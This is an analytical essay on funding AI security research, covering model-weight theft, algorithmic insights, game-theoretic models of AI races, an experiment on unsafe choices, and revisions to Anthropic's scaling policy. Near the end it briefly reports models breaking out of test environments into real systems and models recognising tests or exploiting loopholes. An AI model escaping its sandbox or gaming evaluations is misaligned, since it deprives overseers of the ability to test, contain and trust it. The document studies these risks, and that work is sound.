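# Funding AI security research to reduce misuse and arms-race pressure

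## What AI security research is, and how it bears on misuse and racing

AI security research studies how to keep unauthorised people from obtaining AI systems, how to stop people from doing harm with them, and how to defend against attacks that AI makes easier. AI companies do some of it in-house, and governments and philanthropic funders pay for more. It focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The nonprofit research organisation RAND uses nearly the same definition of frontier models in its 2024 report on AI model theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

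Funders support AI security research because they worry about misuse and racing. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons work. Racing is when developers or states move faster, or take less care, than they would if they trusted rivals to hold back too. The two worries overlap when a model is stolen, because the thief can use it to cause harm and the developer loses its lead.

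### How the meaning of the term grew

A decade ago "AI security" mostly meant adversarial machine learning. Researchers looked for small changes to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it, or added bad examples to the training data ("data poisoning") to see what the finished model would get wrong. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from RAND and the security company Irregular, that this early work assumed the model was a narrow component doing a bounded job, such as spotting fraud, inside a larger system, so fooling it did limited damage.

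That assumption stopped holding with general-purpose language models, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020. Attackers have reason to steal a model that was very expensive to develop, and to misuse one that can find flaws in software. A model that a company lets act on its own inside its network can also do damage there. So Gekker and colleagues define the field much more broadly, as the challenges and practices where cybersecurity and AI meet. Their definition includes protecting models, assessing whether a model makes cyberattacks more likely, building AI tools for defenders, and containing AI agents that may turn malicious.

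The term "AI security" also has a political history. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers tied the new name to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out bias and free speech as concerns of the institute. The responsible minister, Peter Kyle, also said there that the institute's work would not change, so some of the growth in "AI security" is relabelling. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) instead uses the classical definition of security, "protecting information systems against unauthorized use".

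The border with "AI safety" is largely a matter of convention. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries helped to guide, defines a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and as secure if it withstands technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. By this definition, misuse is a safety problem. A broader definition of security is more useful to a funder who cares about misuse and racing. It includes protecting models and the secrets behind them, limiting what people can do with them, defending against AI-enabled attacks, and building tools that rivals can use to check each other's promises. It excludes research on giving a model the right aims, usually called alignment, although the methods for containing a misbehaving model overlap considerably with those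 for keeping out intruders.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The weights are the product of the developer's spending on data, methods and computing power, which is why RAND likens them to crown jewels.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working model immediately, but only that one. Using a stolen insight takes chips, data and engineers, but the thief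 can then apply it to every later model. The paper's example is the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained this method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have improved each one it trained afterwards.

Insights are also much harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a good idea is in code, documents and people's heads, and may be short enough to leak through one overheard phone call.

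AI security research also covers computing hardware. Attackers may want to sabotage a data centre or read what passes through it. One defence against such spying is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data and weights encrypted and isolated even while in use. If the hardware's protections work, even the operator of a rented server cannot read them.

Developers also need to protect access to a running model, because an attacker can be a customer and so doesn't need to break in. A customer can try to talk the model into helping with a crime. A competitor can collect its answers in bulk for distillation, which means training another model on those answers to copy the original's abilities.

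Attackers range from amateurs to intelligence services. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by the resources they can commit to one operation. The weakest is a single person with a few days and up to $1,000. A criminal syndicate might assign ten professionals for months with up to $1 million, and the strongest attacker, a leading state, can assign a thousand specialists for years with up to $1 billion. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match degrees of protection to these classes of attacker.

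Insiders fit the scale badly because they have little money but also need little, since they start with valid credentials. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models, mentions a Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China, and an intern elsewhere who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing its code.

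Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean nobody had managed it, nobody had noticed, or the victims kept quiet. The case for worrying about theft therefore rests on the value of the weights, known break-ins of other kinds, and warnings from intelligence agencies.

### A running model, a stolen copy and an open-weight model

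If an AI model runs only on its developer's servers, someone who wants its help to break into a hospital's network has to send every request through those servers. The developer can therefore apply safeguards, which are measures to stop its own model from being used for harm. It can train the model to refuse, filter the answers, watch for suspicious patterns, and close the accounts involved. A clever attacker may still get through, but the developer has a chance to notice and can then fix the weakness for all users at once.

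These safeguards don't protect a stolen copy. The thief can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests, and nobody outside can see what the thief asks it to do. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that encourage legitimate developers to be careful. But a state that went to great trouble to steal a model has good reason not to share it, so the number of people who can misuse it may stay small.

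An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so its developer cannot recall it or monitor its use. As with a stolen model, users can strip out the safeguards, and there may be a great many users. But the developer chooses to release the model and can prepare. Before release, it can have testers try to misuse the model, or it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Open release also does a lot of good, unlike theft. Researchers can examine the model, developers with little money can build on it, and a clinic can run it without sending patient records to anyone.

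Open-weight models also limit how long other developers' safeguards can prevent misuse. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, an ability that a developer guards well today will soon be free to download, and the safeguards will have delayed access to it by some months. That delay is useful if somebody spends it on defensive research, which reduces the harm an attacker can do whichever model the attacker has. One example is repairing the hospital's software. Another is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that an attacker with excellent instructions still cannot get the ingredients.

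### Racing, competition and arms races

A developer is racing only if it would slow down or take more care if it trusted its rivals to do the same. One that would release its model on the same day whatever anyone else did is competing, perhaps recklessly, but it is not racing. Assurances about rivals would not change that developer's behavior, though a law might. A developer that is racing would welcome a credible way for everyone to ease off.

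Competition can turn into a "race to the bottom", in which each firm cuts its precautions because the others have cut theirs. Within one country, a regulator can sometimes limit this by setting minimum precautions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, stress how much harder that is between states, because no regulator has authority over them.

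An AI race resembles a military arms race, in which states build up weapons because their rivals do. Fear drives both, and Rendall and colleagues count two of the dangers of an AI race, falling behind and stumbling into war, as old ones. But private companies build most frontier models, largely for civilian customers. AI capability also can't be counted the way analysts count missiles, so each side can badly misjudge who is ahead. Another danger, that people lose control of the systems themselves, has no close precedent in earlier arms races. Coming first is no protection against it, and building a system in a hurry might make it more likely.

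The counterfactual also makes racing hard to observe. A company that wants to move fast anyway can claim that its rivals leave it no choice, and outsiders have few ways to check whether that is true.

### How security work touches the race

A developer with a lead has time to test and repair its systems before it pushes on, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead for this purpose. Theft takes that time away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that operations short of stealing model weights can also erase a substantial part of a lead. A developer that expects its work to leak has less reason to pause, since its rival may benefit from the pause. Good security removes that excuse, but the leader may still choose not to slow down. Rendall and colleagues are sceptical that it would. They see little sign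 that the current US administration, which has announced that it wants dominance in AI, cares much whether very advanced systems would have the right aims.

Distrust can stop two states or companies from agreeing to pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up), even if both would prefer it. Each needs a way to tell whether the other is cheating. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping to a limit without having to trust it, and much of it is a security problem. The party under inspection must not be able to tamper with the check, and the check must not become a channel for espionage, or no one will let inspectors in. Confidential computing might help with both if hardware can confirm what a data centre is doing without exposing the model inside. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether states would accept the amount of monitoring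 required, even with good tools.

The third connection is the cost of safeguards. A filter that blocks criminals also blocks some paying customers, testing delays a launch, and monitoring takes staff and computing power. A company that bears these costs while its rival does not will fall behind, and under enough pressure it may drop the safeguard. Research that makes the safeguard cheaper reduces the temptation to drop it, even if the rivals never speak to each other, which probably makes this the most dependable of the connections.

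Security research can also worsen misuse and racing. Strong security slows research, so a company in a hurry may skip it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting algorithmic insights from the most capable states would require isolated facilities, staff vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and conversation. Better security also makes a lead more worth racing for, because rivals find it harder to steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive, lasting advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, partly because of espionage. If so, strong security removes one argument against racing. Chaver, who wants more people to work on security, lists concentrated power and a pre-emptive strike among the risks that such work might increase. Defensive research can also aid misuse, since a tool that finds flaws for the people who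 repair software will find them for attackers as well. A funder can design its program to avoid some of these side effects.

Because the effects conflict, the order of a funder's decisions matters. The funder first has to understand who is racing, if anyone, and what they fear, since a developer that fears spies needs different help from one that fears a cheaper rival. It can then choose a way to ease the race, and only then does it make sense to rank the research problems, because the value of a better lock or inspection device depends on which fear is driving the race. Next, it funds the work, deciding who does it and who gets to see the results. Last, it has to check whether anyone slowed down or took more care as a result. This step is the hardest because the funder has to find out what developers would have done otherwise, which is also why racing is hard to observe.

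## How racing raises risk: the models worked through

Economists can use a mathematical model to compare how fast developers go when they race with how fast they would go if they trusted each other. Those who model AI races usually assume that each developer does the best it can given what the others do, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would change on its own. A race is a trap when every developer would prefer a slower outcome but none can get there alone.

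The catastrophe in these models is mostly an accident or a loss of control over AI. The same mathematics applies to misuse to the extent that it harms the developers themselves. But much of the harm from a cyberattack or a weapon would fall on people outside the race, so developers would probably give it even less weight.

### Two teams and one choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model that many later ones extend or respond to. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI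 works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so a team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has capability 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and B could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7. So A cuts its precautions, B cuts further, and this continues until A's safety level is 0.3. A's score is then 0.5, which B can match only by dropping every precaution, and that would make B's own project certain to fail. A therefore wins the race, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

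If enmity is halved to 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.6, for a score of 0.2. B would have to lower its safety below 0.3 to overtake A, so winning would be worth at most 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so B has no reason to reduce its safety to win, and the risk of disaster falls to 40 percent.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If B steals A's methods and the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk at full enmity therefore rises from 70 to 90 percent. Sharing the prize lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give away part of its profits, and shows that this works exactly like lower enmity. In the example, pledging half the prize to causes that both teams value as much as their own success would raise A's safety from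 0.3 to 0.6.

More teams usually make things worse. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and μ and e both equal 1. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and winning is worth s, its safety level. But with two teams, it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = 0.5, so the risk is 50 percent. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. Safety drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

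More surprisingly, information can raise the risk. If the two teams learn both capabilities, their average risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. When skill counts for more (μ = 2), the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if everyone is ignorant, 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if everything is public. A team that can see how small its lead is knows when it has to cut corners to keep it. Public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and skill counts for little, but ignorance is never riskier than either.

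However, I would be wary of using that result to argue for secrecy, because the teams choose only once, so none of them can see a rival slow down and then do the same.

### Races with many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use an evolutionary model in which developers respond to each other and copy whichever strategies have been succeeding. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start by taking precautions and then repeat whatever their rival did last. Skipping precautions makes a developer s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains.

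When the race is short and the final prize is large, two careless developers split the prize s times sooner than two careful ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Being careful is therefore better for the group if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent when careless developers are 1.5 times as fast. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent at the same speed. Between 33 and 78 percent, almost all developers end up careless, even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful.

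Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle range. Above it, developers are careful anyway, and below it, rules would only slow beneficial development. They find the same ranges when a setback also hurts the other racers. But they measure welfare as the racers' average payoff, so their conclusion about the lower range holds only if outsiders aren't hurt.

Careful and conditional developers do better in a long race, because earnings along the way outweigh the distant final prize. They displace careless developers even at a 60 percent setback risk, at which careless developers win a short race. Real people also seem to respond to their position in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

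### How much faster do racing labs go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time is lost when three AI companies, or labs, race. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety, and gets through the period in 18 months.

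The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Part of it comes from using a capable model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. In the baseline, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the risk at that level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure adds to it. If safety research taught the labs nothing, slowing down would only add exposure.

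A lab that halves its capability research doesn't take twice as long. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its pace. At a constant share x, research capacity then doubles every 12 months, and the research done in T months is proportional to √x × (2^(T/12) − 1). (AI also speeds up its own development in the model, but by the same factor at each level of capability, so it drops out of the comparison.)

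Every lab needs the same total amount of research to finish. At full speed, T is 18 months, so the bracket is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83. Halving x divides √x by 1.41, so the bracket has to be 1.41 times as large, or 2.59. Then 2^(T/12) is 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving x delays the lab by only about four months because its computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

Labs move faster than they would if they set their pace together, for two reasons. First, the prize for arriving first is half of the industry's value at the end of the period, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. Second, a catastrophe at one lab destroys the stakes of all three, but that lab considers only its own stake when deciding how fast to go.

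To compare these forces, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab accepted it. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, since it offsets a month's discounting. A racing lab requires a reduction of Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. In percentage points this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3, of which the prize accounts for 7.5. The total is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

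| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

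The top row is an input. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes the 50 percent share, and then sets κ so that racing labs choose that share. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to depend on speed for labs to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do, or that the prize is what drives them. Under the common rule, capability research practically stops, at 0.06 percent, and the labs wait nearly six years for their growing computing power to carry them through. If they will accept only one year of delay, the best rule still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

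The model doesn't work if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because no value of κ then makes racing labs settle on 50 percent. In the second case, impatience and the shared hazard alone push labs past that share. The 11.8 percent limit is a problem because AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent in surveys Gan cites. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but nobody knows by how much.

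The share of the added risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order of removal and on the inputs. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the full-speed probability is 25 percent instead of 75. In all of these cases, labs go faster than they would jointly choose, and both the prize and the shared-hazard problem contribute.

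The number of labs affects risk much as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. For the table, Gan assumes that when all labs do the same amount of research, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab instead adds its own hazard, each lab may do less research in response, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

One lab's restraint does relatively little to lower the risk. If a single lab drops to the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three labs.

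Requiring more safety work also leaves the risk high. If every lab has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Gan expects little slowing from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 because it covers safety audits but not speed.

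If safety research became 25 percent more productive and labs kept the same speed, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would respond by raising their research share to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Over the range Gan tried, going faster cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. The research is still well worth having, but anyone who assumes a fixed speed will overestimate its value.

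The model's oddest result is that labs would slow all the way to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would raise a hazard that it shared in full. I think this is better read as a demonstration of how much the prize matters than as an argument against protecting algorithmic insights. The catastrophe in Gan's model is misaligned AI, so the model leaves out what criminals or hostile states could do with published methods. It also leaves out foreign rivals, and Gan notes that delayed publication or private research would bring back part of the contest.

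### Can a large enough danger stop a race?

It seems natural that developers would stop if the danger were great enough. Two recent models give opposite answers.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

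In one of their examples, safety advances at half the top speed of capability. Each unit of capability adds 2 to the growth of a firm's own profits and takes 1 from its rival's. Two firms that race each gain half a unit more capability per period than two that pace themselves, so their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing pays better even when both firms do it, and pacing can't last. If the hazard is above 0.5 × 2, or 1, racing can't last, because a leader gains by holding at the safe limit for a while even against a rival that never slows.

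At hazards between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can sustain itself. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. If the rival slowed down too, both firms would do better. Even when the danger is great, the leader may keep racing if safety knowledge is already far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would cost too much.

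*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to deploying an AI as capable as people at every mental task. Deploying it costs I. With probability π it works safely and is worth V. If it fails, both players lose D. The player who deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. If the winner takes everything, the other player expects −(1 − π)D.

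If V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 500, deploying first is worth 50 − 250 − 10 = −210, and coming second is worth −250. Both are losses, but deploying first is better by 40. If the disaster is ten times worse (D = 5,000), the payoffs become −2,460 and −2,500, and the difference is still 40, because the expected damage is the same whoever deploys first. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it gets wider as D grows.

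The incentive to race is stronger if each player thinks its own AI is the safer one. A player who gives its own system a 50 percent chance of working and its rival's 40 percent has an additional reason to go first, worth 0.1 × D, and this reason grows with the size of the potential catastrophe.

The two models differ in what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so waiting doesn't prevent anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the hazard for both firms, and its rival may slow down as well.

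A small chance of mutual restraint is enough to undo the cancellation. Suppose the rival might also hold back if the first player does, and that both then get 0. In the example with D = 500, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of this exceeds 16 percent. With D = 5,000, the threshold is 1.6 percent. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal as soon as there is any chance that restraint will be mutual. Tan's result is correct for players who are sure that their rival will go ahead, which may be true in the last days of a race, but it applies poorly to the years before.

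In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms would stop racing if the other did, but suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. The outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. With a lot of trust, two firms that are both willing to stop almost always do.

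States may face the same problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race. When the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the value of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. When the harm is smaller, the outcome depends on how far apart the states are. States that are nearly level have the strongest incentive to race, while a clear leader may pause even if the laggard keeps racing. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the paper's reasoning agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's.

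### What research could change

Research can affect four quantities in these models: the prize, the hazard, the lead, and what rivals can see of each other.

The prize has the clearest effect. If a head start counted for half as much in Gan's model, racing labs would cut their research share from 50 to 8 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If it counted for twice as much, they would raise that share to the maximum. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. It also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Most security research doesn't change the prize, though protection against theft may increase it.

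Lowering the hazard, the obvious aim of safety research, can also encourage speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, research that cut the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 would take the firms out of the range where pacing can last. Faster progress in safety knowledge has the opposite effect. If that knowledge advanced at 0.6 of top speed instead of 0.5, the hazard at which permanent racing breaks down would fall from 1 to 0.8. The theory therefore gives funders a reason to prefer research that extends what developers can do safely over research that makes it less dangerous to go too far. In practice a single project will often do both, and I doubt a funder could reliably tell the two effects apart in advance.

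A race is safest when one team has a large lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or when no team can gain a lead, as under Gan's ideal openness. It is dangerous when the lead is narrow enough for a rival to overturn by speeding up, and partial theft produces such leads. This is a good reason to fund protection for whoever is ahead, provided that the leader uses its lead to take precautions. All of these models assume that it will if doing so is in its interest.

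The models seem to disagree about whether seeing rivals' progress raises risk, but they consider different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't respond to restraint, and this information raises the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival slow down and do the same, and hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. For example, if safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gets three months ahead before its rival can react.

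Even that second kind of information can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, and only much faster monitoring restores it. A verification project that only partly succeeds may do less good than its funder hopes. The most useful tool would quickly show that a rival has slowed down, while revealing as little as possible about how far ahead or behind it is.

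## How far developers and states are racing now

If the formal models are right, people will drop precautions when a rival does, and perhaps also when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, bears on both predictions. Both researchers also worked on the evolutionary model in *To regulate or not*.

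### A race between strangers

The researchers paired people online and told each player that they represented a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average.

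Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the proportion of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

These payoffs make it tempting to be slightly less careful than the other player. Two players who choose Safe for nine rounds finish with 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright. Even at the 90 percent maximum, that one choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points.

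The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

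The rival's last move mattered much more. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70 percent chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. If there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would occur 4.8 percent of the time in one version of the analysis and 11.3 percent in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds fell slightly with each step behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

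Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made anyone less careful. Unlike in the AI industry, a setback hurt only the winner, the stakes were a few pounds, and, most importantly, players saw each other's choice after every round. Companies see their rivals' launches but rarely know which tests a rival skipped. People's tendency to match the care they see a rival take is probably the result that carries over best.

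### What Anthropic has promised, and on what condition

Some of the clearest written evidence about real companies comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Since 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

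The commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

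In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It had previously promised strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now promises weaker safeguards and will go further only if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. It also turned security at roughly SL4, which is meant to stop state-level thieves, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

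Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets conditions for delaying "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. Neither commitment applies if a close competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell how careful it is, although Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider a pause.

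This is very close to the definition of racing, because the company says it would hold back if it could trust others to do the same. That condition will be hard to meet. Axios reported on a safety ranking in which the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got failing marks for publishing no safety framework.

However, the policy is better evidence that Anthropic expects a race than that one is already under way. The company mainly worries that it might pause while less careful developers carry on, and it writes that this has not yet happened. Semafor reported that one executive, explaining the change to TIME, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

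A company without rivals might have made some of the same changes. The old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the highest level of security isn't currently achievable. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worry more that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, mostly without a legal obligation.

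Other revisions seem to have little to do with rivals. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its then-current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Its argument, which critics can call convenient, was that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees who might steal the model.

### Testing, delays and unreleased models

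The "safety level" in the formal models corresponds most closely to how long and how carefully a developer tests a model, but testing time is an ambiguous measure. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). The pauses temporarily reduced testing, but the companies made them out of caution.

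Even if a company keeps its testing schedule unchanged, it may learn less about a model before release than it used to. Models now more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed as a result.

Some recent decisions don't fit a simple race. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyberattack abilities. It didn't wait for its main rival, Anthropic, which announced at around the same time that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's delay may have been short, though. By 1 September it was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers,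 according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

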